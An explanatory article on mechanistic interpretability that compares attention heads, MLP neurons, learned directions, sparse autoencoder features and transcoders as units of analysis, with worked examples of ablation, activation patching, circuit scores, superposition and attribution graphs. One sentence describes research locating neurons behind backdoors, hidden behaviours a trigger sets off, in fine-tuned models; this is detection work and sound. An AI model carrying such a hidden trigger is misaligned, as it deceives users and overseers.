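# How the choice of analysis unit changes conclusions in model internals research

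## The parts of a transformer that researchers analyse

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining and altering its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A language model produces hundreds of thousands of activations for every word it reads, so researchers have to decide what to count as one part of the model. This choice of the unit of analysis can heavily affect their conclusions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced the same tasks through the same models. They found stable but general-purpose mechanisms when the units were attention heads and MLP blocks, the large building blocks of the network, and task-specific but unstable ones when the units were single neurons.

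Many of the field's results are claims that a behaviour or a piece of information depends on particular units and not on others. These are called localization claims. To judge one, readers need to know roughly how a transformer works and which of its parts researchers can analyse.

### One token's path through a layer

A transformer, the dominant design for language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in the way that most later work adopts. Each token has a residual stream, a running sum of vectors that begins as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, and what one layer adds stays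 there unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model should continue with "Mary". It predicts the next word from the residual stream of the last token, "to", so information about the names has to reach that position.

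Attention heads do this moving. A layer of GPT-2 small has 12 of them, working in parallel. Each head compares a query vector made from "to" with a key vector made from every token so far, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then adds up information from those tokens according to the weights. For the token at position $i$, the head's output is

$$h_i = W_O W_V \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j$$

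where $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector of token $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is the weight on it. The matrix $W_V$ compresses the vector into a smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and $W_O$ expands the result to full size. (Modern models also normalize the vector before each block, a step these formulas leave out.)

Programmers usually write attention in another way. They stack the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the two descriptions are equivalent, because the large matrix splits into one slice per head:

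$$W_O\,(r^1; r^2; \dots) = \sum_k W_O^k\, r^k$$

Here $r^k$ is the result of head $k$ before the output matrix is applied. The heads of one layer therefore work independently, and each adds a separate vector to a sum. A researcher can delete or replace one of those vectors without changing the others.

The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block) comes next, and it treats each token separately. A first matrix maps the residual-stream vector to a hidden vector, typically about four times as long. A nonlinear function then acts on each hidden entry by itself, and a second matrix, the down projection, maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the block's output as a weighted sum,

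$$m = \sum_u n_u\, w_u$$

in which $n_u$ is the value of hidden entry $u$ after the nonlinearity and $w_u$ is a fixed vector that this entry adds to the stream, in proportion to its value. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at "to" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

### Neurons, heads, directions and features

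An MLP neuron is one entry of that hidden vector, taken after the nonlinearity and before the down projection. Its activation is a single number, so a researcher can list the inputs on which it is high and look for a pattern. The nonlinearity acts on each entry separately, so mixing the entries would change what the block computes. Axes that the architecture or the training singles out in this way form a privileged basis.

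Papers define "neuron" differently. Ferrando and colleagues use the word only for values that come directly out of an element-wise nonlinearity. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of units of analysis, applies it to any single coordinate of any activation vector, while acknowledging that this obscures how coordinates in different places often encode different kinds of features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses the same broad definition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features took the neurons from the output of the MLP block, after the down projection, where no nonlinearity singles out the axes. Two papers that disagree about neurons may therefore have measured different objects. Below, "neuron"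 means an MLP neuron, and an entry of the residual-stream vector is called a residual coordinate.

When researchers treat an attention head as a single unit, they include its whole output vector. Many studies analyse heads alongside whole MLP blocks and call both components. The models that Li and Subramani examined have between 234 and 1,188 components, compared with 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. The small number of components makes them easy to search, but a head's output has many dimensions and can carry several kinds of information at once. Mueller and colleagues describe heads as almost always polysemantic, meaning that one head responds to, or does, several unrelated things. Neurons are often polysemantic too.

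A direction is a vector in activation space, and researchers use the projection of an activation onto it to measure the strength of some property. If $u$ is a unit vector for positive sentiment and $x$ is the model's activation on a text, $u \cdot x$ measures how positive the model's internal representation of that text is. A direction usually combines many coordinates. To find one, a researcher can train a linear classifier on activations from positive and negative sentences and take the vector perpendicular to its decision boundary, or subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other. Either way, the researcher calculates the coefficients rather than reading them from the model. There are infinitely many directions, so researchers can't test them all as they can with attention heads, and the usual methods need labelled examples of a property the researcher already has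 in mind.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for directions without labels. They answer to a hypothesis called superposition, on which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, and gets away with it because few features are active on any one input. An SAE is a small network that researchers train, after the fact, to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 3 models, define the encoder and the decoder as

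$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a long list of feature activations $f(x)$, nearly all of them zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one dictionary entry, and the decoder adds up the active directions in proportion to their activations. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ keeps the list non-negative and sparse. Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. TopK keeps only the $K$ largest values, and JumpReLU removes every value below a learned threshold. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, so the full decomposition needs an error term:

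$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$$

Training minimizes a loss with two parts,

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where $S$ is either the sum of the feature activations or the number of them that are not zero. A larger $\lambda$ buys sparsity at the price of a worse reconstruction. In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on a model with 70 million parameters, the error term held 1 to 15 percent of the variance of the activations.

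An SAE feature is one dictionary entry, with its direction and its activation on a given input. McDougall and colleagues prefer to call it a latent, to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the concepts the model supposedly represents. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted such features from a one-layer transformer. Anthropic, which published the work, says they decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* range from about 16,000 to a million entries.

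### Partitions, axes and dictionaries

These units differ both in size and in how they divide the model. Heads form a partition of the attention block, since each head produces its own part of the block's output and the parts add up to the whole.

Analysing neurons or directions involves a choice of axes. For example, an activation might have the coordinates (3, 4). Both coordinates are active, so whatever the vector represents looks spread over the two. If the axes are rotated so that one points along (0.6, 0.8), the same vector has the coordinates (5, 0), and a single axis captures what it represents. Both sets of coordinates describe the vector exactly. Elhage and colleagues noted that the residual stream can be rotated in this way without changing the model's behaviour, as long as the surrounding matrices are changed to match.

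A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a dictionary with more entries than the space has dimensions. In two dimensions, the dictionary might contain (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is then either three times the first entry plus four times the second, or five times the third. Training favours the third entry alone because the sparsity term penalises the sum of the feature activations, which is 5 for that description and 7 for the other. An SAE feature therefore depends on the training objective and the size of the dictionary as well as on the model.

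A circuit is a subset of a model's units, and the connections between them, that is said to carry out a behaviour. It is a small subgraph of the model's computational graph, in which each node is a unit and each edge is a route by which one unit influences another. The definition does not specify the type of unit, so researchers who study circuits must still choose one, such as heads, neurons or features. Wang and colleagues allowed neurons, heads or embeddings as nodes but in practice worked with heads. Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features and included the error terms as nodes so that the computational graph still reproduced the whole model.

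The reported size of a circuit also depends on how researchers count its nodes. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, while Li and Subramani count each component or neuron once. Under the first method, a "circuit of 200 neurons" may contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons.

### Interventions

A unit's activation may correlate with a property without affecting the behaviour under study. To test a localization claim, researchers therefore change the unit's activation while the model runs, let the later layers recompute, and measure the effect on the output.

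Ablation replaces the activation with a fixed value. Zero ablation uses zero, which is simple but arbitrary, because later parts of the model may depend on the unit's usual level as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which substitutes the unit's average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that stays constant. If a head always outputs some name, for example, mean ablation removes the identity of the name but keeps the information that it is a name. In the Mary and John sentences, one name always occurs twice. Averaging over those sentences would have kept the information that a name is repeated, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

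Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with the value it takes on a different input. Marks and colleagues give the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers". The measure $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". One runs the model on "The teachers", stores the activation $a$ of some unit, runs the model on "The teacher" with the stored value in place of the unit's own, and records the change in $m$:

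$$IE = m(x_{clean} \mid a = a_{patch}) - m(x_{clean})$$

This is the unit's indirect effect. A large positive value means that the unit carries information about number that the model uses when it picks the verb. The method extends to a direction $u$ by swapping only the part of the activation that lies along it,

$$x_{new} = x - (u \cdot x)\,u + (u \cdot x')\,u$$

with $x'$ the activation from the other input. Everything perpendicular to $u$ stays as it was.

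Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every unit, which is feasible for a few hundred components and very slow for 350,000 neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of $m$, that is, by how fast $m$ would change if the activation moved slightly:

$$IE \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{patch} - a_{clean})$$

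The gradient-based estimate assumes that the model's output changes linearly between the two inputs, so it is inaccurate where the model is nonlinear. Marks and colleagues found that it underestimated effects in the earliest layers. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combined this idea with the scoring of connections in a method called EAP-IG, and its circuits reproduced the models' behaviour better than those from the plain gradient. A newer method, relevance patching (RelP), changes the rules for passing the gradient back through the nonlinear steps and needs only one backward pass. Researchers can use any of these methods to choose units, but they still have to intervene on those units to check whether they matter.

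Results also depend on the choice of intervention. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to reach with activation patching than with mean ablation, but that the resulting circuits were less complete. In *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that ablating a circuit establishes an effect for the ablation, measure and prompts used, but does not by itself establish that the behaviour has a unique location.

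### Faithfulness and completeness

Two scores are in common use for circuits. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Completeness measures how much remains when the circuit itself is ablated, so here a low score is the good one. Write $m(M)$ for the measure on the full model $M$, $m(C)$ for its value when only the circuit $C$ is intact, $m(M \setminus C)$ for its value when only the rest is intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ for its value when every unit is ablated. In the form that Arora and colleagues use,

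$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 and 0. Suppose that the measure is the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, and that four runs give these made-up values:

| Units ablated | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2 |
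| All | 0.2 |
| All outside the circuit | 3.8 |
| Only the circuit | 1.2 |

Faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.2) / (4.2 − 0.2) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.2) / (4.2 − 0.2) = 0.25. The circuit is nearly sufficient by itself, but the model keeps a quarter of the behaviour without it, so other units must be able to produce part of the behaviour. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found real cases where a small set of neurons reproduced a prediction, but removing them left much of the predicted word's probability intact. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. If the units outside the circuit mostly work against the right answer, ablating them might raise the logit difference to 4.6, which gives a faithfulness of 1.1.

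Older papers use the same words for different quantities. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as a plain difference. Their circuit of attention heads came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, and so kept 87 percent of it. Their completeness test was much stricter than the ratio above. They imagined a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. One of them alone is perfectly faithful and still only half of the explanation. To catch such cases they required the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the removal of *any* subset $K$ of the circuit's units:

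$$|\,m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)\,| \text{ should be small for every } K$$

The simpler score covers only the case in which $K$ is the whole circuit, which is enough to expose the twin circuits but doesn't test smaller subsets. The number of subsets grows exponentially with circuit size, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses the simpler test because too small a sample of subsets may be unreliable. Wang and colleagues did sample subsets, and their circuit looked complete when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But a greedy search that picked heads one by one to maximise the mismatch found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the full model's logit difference.

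## The case for attention heads and neurons

Wang and colleagues built their circuit out of attention heads, which, like MLP neurons, are part of every transformer's architecture. Researchers who favour these units want to study the parts a model computes with, without relying on a second trained network.

### Exactness and cost

Each attention head adds its own vector to the residual stream, so deleting a head removes exactly that vector. Setting a neuron's activation to zero likewise removes exactly one vector from the MLP block's output. Together, the heads and neurons account for everything the attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream, apart from constant bias terms.

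A sparse autoencoder (SAE) always has an error term, because its learned features only approximate the model. Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce object that nobody can interpret this term. A researcher can delete a feature exactly by holding the error term fixed, but if some of the behaviour runs through the error term, the circuit includes a node that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues also point to two faults in SAE features. In feature splitting, one feature breaks up into several narrower ones. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that fit it, because a narrower feature activates instead.

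Heads and neurons also require no extra training to identify, whereas researchers have to train an SAE for each model and each location in it. Mueller and colleagues add that learned directions have their own confounds, because finding them relies on random optimization or considerable manual effort.

Not having to train a dictionary helps most when following a model through training. Every saved copy of the model has the same heads and neurons in the same places, while a dictionary trained on one copy may fit the next one badly. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original to find the neurons behind backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. A neuron's role may still change during training. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already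 Clean*, describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself".

Another good reason to treat neurons as units is that the architecture makes them a privileged basis. This doesn't establish that neurons are interpretable, because a privileged axis need not encode a single feature, as de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*.

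### How readable neurons are

For several years, most of the field thought neurons were too polysemantic to be worth studying. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls two results from 2023. Bricken and colleagues scored the median neuron of their one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now attributes these results to weak tools and old models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained.

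A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Most current models use gated MLP blocks, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual-stream vector $x$:

$$a = \sigma(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_{gate} \cdot x, \quad u = w_{up} \cdot x$$

The result can be negative as well as positive. When the activation is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so the neuron roughly computes

$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right]$$

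A neuron's value is large and positive only when $g+u$ is large, and large and negative only when $g-u$ is large. The positive and negative poles therefore respond to roughly perpendicular input directions. For this reason, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) count each neuron as two features in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Someone who treats both poles as one feature will see two unrelated meanings in the neuron, even if each pole has only one.

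Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from growth of the "iy" kind, in which a neuron extends from one case to neighbouring cases, and an observer who sees only the end points would assume they are unrelated. Cammarata also retracts a well-known example of superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought this stored the car feature so that later neurons could recover it. According to the essay, no later neuron reads that combination.

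The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata acknowledges that it changes with the cut-off for weak activations and with how similar two meanings must be to count as one. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), examines how neurons affect the rest of the network. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each forward pass in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They also gave a second model short descriptions of neurons, which it used to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though passages on closely related subjects would be a harder test than random text. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

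Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" both on a question about a password cracker (John the Ripper) and on a question about the author of a Gospel (John the Evangelist). It looks polysemantic if judged only by the inputs that activate it. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this result does not show that each neuron has one meaning overall.

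Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token when all were allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the number kept was about twenty times higher in the largest model than in the smallest. This makes a full account of one prediction much longer, though it doesn't show whether a single neuron has a clear role.

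Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these "neuron features" made up between 5.9 percent of the dictionary (in the smallest model) and 37.1 percent (in the largest), but they accounted for 57.9 to 82.8 percent of all feature activations. They were also more likely to recur when the researchers trained the same transcoder twice from different random starting values. In most set-ups, the majority of the features that appeared both times were neuron features. A dictionary of a million entries had only about 22,000 recurring features, close to the number of neuron poles in that layer (20,480).

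The two researchers also measured how each network's output responds to small changes in its input. The transcoder's response had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real MLP block's. Its neuron features alone scored the same, while its other features scored only about 0.05. On this evidence, much of what a transcoder gets right about the block's local computation was already available in the neurons.

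Neurons did less well as a compact replacement for the block. When Shabalin and Piotrowski ran the model with only the most active neurons, its predictions drifted further from the original than with a transcoder. They then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output. This kept the predictions closer to the original than a transcoder did, although the reconstruction of the block's output was still worse. This is a strong result for neurons, but the original argument that they need no trained add-on and leave no error applies only to the complete set. A set small enough to read leaves an error, and here it needed some training to beat a transcoder on predictions.

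Some concepts also have no dedicated neuron. The researchers took 1,500 two-word phrases and checked whether the unit that best matched each phrase activated most strongly on it. The best-matching transcoder feature did for 75.6 percent of phrases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but clearly harder over their full range. In early layers, few transcoder features matched neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the colour red activated three polysemantic neurons, while the transcoder had cleaner "red" features that each combined two to four neurons.

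### Heads with several roles

Attention heads are usually polysemantic too. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out how many heads in GPT-2 small have a single role. For each layer they joined the outputs of its 12 heads into one long vector and trained an SAE on it. The direction $d_i$ of each SAE feature then splits into 12 slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much of the feature comes from that head:

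$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each of the model's 144 heads, they inspected by hand the ten features with the highest share $h_{i,k}$. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They concluded that about 90 percent of the heads perform at least two different tasks.

That estimate is based on human judgement of a small sample of learned features, and an SAE can learn misleading ones. Kissane and colleagues therefore checked one head, 10.2 (layer 10, head 2), without using the SAE. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and helps to complete URLs by predicting the random-looking characters after "pic.twitter.com/" and similar addresses. They made a synthetic dataset for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 raised the loss most on both datasets.

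The test confirms that head 10.2 has two roles, but the figure for the other heads still depends on the SAE. Behaviours can still be localized to heads. The test ablated whole heads and showed that, among those in layer 10, digit copying and URL completion both depend most on 10.2. It would be a mistake to conclude that 10.2 is "the digit-copying head". A researcher who had tested only digits would have given it that label, and anyone who then removed the head to stop the copying would have damaged URL completion too.

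One remedy is to keep the head but divide its output into smaller parts. Mueller and colleagues mention early evidence that individual dimensions of a head's output have their own meanings. The researcher can then say which head matters and which part of its output is responsible, but must again choose among directions to find that part.

### Functions shared between heads

The opposite problem is that several heads may carry out one function together. Researchers call this attention head superposition. Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE per layer, rather than one per head, so that each SAE could find features that combine several heads' outputs.

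Suppose one attention head writes the vector (1, 1) and another writes (1, −1), where the two coordinates stand for different properties. Each head on its own seems to write both properties, but their sum, (2, 0), contains only the first. Ablating the first head leaves (1, −1), which halves the first property and introduces the second. Some of the measured damage would then come from the second property, which was absent from the heads' combined output in the intact model.

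In a case like this, neither head performs the function alone, and experiments on single heads give a distorted picture of both. Researchers can still correctly attribute the function to the pair, and deleting the pair is as exact as deleting one head. Head-level analysis can therefore handle shared functions if it treats groups of heads as the unit.

The relevant groups of heads are hard to find. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, but 10,296 pairs of heads and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. A search that starts from the heads with the largest individual effects will miss a group whose members each have a small effect. It is hard to tell from the survey of GPT-2 small how often this happens, because the survey picked out the features most concentrated in each head and so was least likely to include features spread evenly over a layer.

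### Self-repair after ablation

Ablating a head can also cause other heads to compensate, an effect known as self-repair. The ablation removes only that head's output, but later layers then compute from an altered residual stream and may produce some of what is missing. When they do, the ablation underestimates the head's importance.

Suppose that head A adds 1.5 to the logit difference, and that a later head B adds nothing while A is working but 1.2 when A is absent (the numbers are again invented). Four experiments would then give different answers:

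| Intervention | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Ablate A | 0.3 |
| Ablate B | 0 |
| Ablate A and B | 1.5 |
| Ablate A, hold B at its original value | 1.5 |

Ablating A alone makes it look almost irrelevant, although it supplies the whole 1.5 in the normal run. B looks irrelevant too. Mueller and colleagues connect this with what the causality literature sometimes calls preemption, where a component has a causal effect only once an earlier one is gone.

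Self-repair therefore weakens negative claims more than positive ones. If the behaviour collapses when a head is ablated, it depended on that head under that ablation, but a small effect doesn't show that the head contributed nothing. Head A contributes 1.5 in the intact model, yet the model loses only 0.3 without it. A paper that reports only the loss can't rule out a large contribution. One way to measure the contribution is to hold the later heads at their original values.

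Mueller and colleagues note that preemption may also occur in components other than attention heads, including MLP blocks, and they want researchers to find out how common it is there. Moving to a smaller unit would not by itself solve the problem.

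## The case for directions and learned sparse features

The architecture defines a model's heads and neurons, but training need not give each of them a single meaning. A model might represent "this text is in French" as a direction that combines hundreds of neurons, or the outputs of several heads. Researchers who use directions as their unit therefore expect heads and neurons to look polysemantic, as most heads in GPT-2 small did when Kissane and colleagues inspected them.

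Transformer blocks pass information to each other through the residual stream, which has no neurons, so even a researcher who trusts MLP neurons as units of analysis needs directions of some kind to describe that information.

### Three features in two dimensions

The theoretical argument rests on superposition. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate it with colours. Suppose that a model has only two dimensions and gives three colours these directions:

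$$w_{red} = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_{green} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_{blue} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The three directions are 120 degrees apart, as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. The activation is the sum of the three, each multiplied by its colour's strength. One can read a colour back by taking the dot product of the activation with that colour's direction.

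If only red is active, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0) and the readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Green and blue are absent, but their directions overlap with red's, so each readout picks up some interference. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero and recovers 1, 0, 0. The same works for the other two colours:

| Active colour | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Readouts (red, green, blue) | After ReLU |
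|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

An analyst who looks only at the two coordinates would call the first one polysemantic, because it responds to all three colours. Red would seem localized in that coordinate, while green and blue would seem spread over both. Ablation would appear to confirm this. Setting the second coordinate to zero does nothing to red, but it turns green into (−0.5, 0), for which the green and blue readouts are both 0.25. The analyst would report that the second coordinate separates green from blue and that no unit stands for green. These findings are correct for the coordinates, but the analyst would miss that the model stores all three colours in the same way. Red looks special only because one axis happens to run along it, and turning the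 axes by 120 degrees would make green the localized colour instead.

The scheme works only if few features are active at once. With red and green both at strength 1, the ReLU recovers 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which is the right pair at half strength. With all three at strength 1, the activation is (0, 0), so the ReLU recovers none of them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also show that a dark red (red at ⅓ and nothing else) and a salmon (red at 1, green and blue at ⅔) produce the same activation, (⅓, 0).

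Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for well-spread directions in $d$ dimensions, a ReLU readout can identify any combination of active features up to a size of order $\sqrt{d}$. If the active features are random, the readout almost always succeeds up to order $d / \log n$, where $n$ is the number of stored features. A space can therefore hold many more features than it has dimensions, provided that most of them are off at any moment.

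*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks trained to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, networks of this type learned to store more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. The experiment used artificial features with controlled sparsity, so it shows that superposition can arise but not how much of it a language model contains.

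Polysemantic neurons aren't enough to show that a network uses superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons also become polysemantic when features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neuron axes. In that case there are no more features than dimensions, and the features don't interfere. The meaningful units are still directions, so the case for directions holds even without superposition, but the case for very large dictionaries depends on it, because a dictionary would otherwise need no more entries than there are dimensions.

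Cammarata, who argues for neurons, disputes the superposition premise using InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. When researchers first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made them hard to interpret, the problem should have remained. This is good evidence that people blamed superposition for at least one problem it didn't cause. However, it concerns an image model, and the residual stream of a language model still has no neurons to interpret.

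### Two ways to look for directions

Researchers who treat directions as the right unit disagree about how to find them. One group trains a dictionary, such as an SAE or a transcoder, on unlabelled activations and then works out what its entries mean. The other group chooses a concept first, such as sentiment or grammatical number, and looks for the direction or subspace that represents it. Its tools include linear classifiers, often called probes, and distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace whose values researchers can swap between inputs to test a causal hypothesis.

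Searching for a named concept answers a clear question but can't find a concept nobody thought to look for. Finding the named concept may also reveal little about how the network computes. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by strength, from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation, and they place the claim a successful probe supports near the bottom. Claims near the top require an intervention.

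A dictionary can reveal unexpected concepts, but it is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely. Its entries may therefore not be the model's own variables, and the usual scores are a poor guide to whether they are. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Dictionaries trained from different random seeds also contain different features. For both directions and learned sparse features, the best evidence comes from changing a direction and observing what the model does.

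### From autoencoders to transcoders

An SAE reconstructs the activation it reads, so it describes what is present at one point in the model. If one SAE is placed before an MLP block and another after it, features in the first affect features in the second through all the neurons of the block. Because those neurons are nonlinear, the effect of one feature depends on which others are active.

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE and a different target. It reads the input $x$ of an MLP block and learns to produce the block's output $y$:

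$$a = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,a, \qquad L = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(a)$$

A transcoder is trained to approximate an MLP block's output from its input, so researchers can remove the block and run the transcoder in its place. Each feature reads from the residual stream along its encoder direction and writes along its decoder direction, and the only nonlinear step is the feature's own activation function. Apart from the effects of attention and normalization, the influence of one transcoder feature on the input to a later one is then a product of weights.

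Researchers at Anthropic went a step further. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the explanations. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features only activated other Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with features in the first layer, and the average path from input to output on this prompt fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

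In the ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other through the layers. The shorter path in the cross-layer version omits this interaction, which may also occur in the original model. The choice between two kinds of learned feature can therefore change the apparent mechanism on a single prompt.

### How an attribution graph is built

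Ameisen and colleagues use the transcoder to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead to one output token on one prompt. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store its attention weights and normalization factors, which stay fixed from then on.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder. At every layer and token position, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstructed one, so that the final output matches the original exactly.
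3. Create a node for each active feature at each token position, each input token, each of these error terms and each likely output token.
4. Calculate the edges, which show how much each node contributes directly to each later one.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
6. Group features that play the same role on this prompt into "supernodes" and label them by hand.

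The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from its decoder to the target's encoder, including those through the fixed attention weights. Since nothing nonlinear is left between them, the contributions simply add. With invented numbers, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.2. If another feature contributes 0.6 and an error node −0.2, "say Austin" receives 1.6 in total, and the ReLU-like threshold then decides whether it activates.

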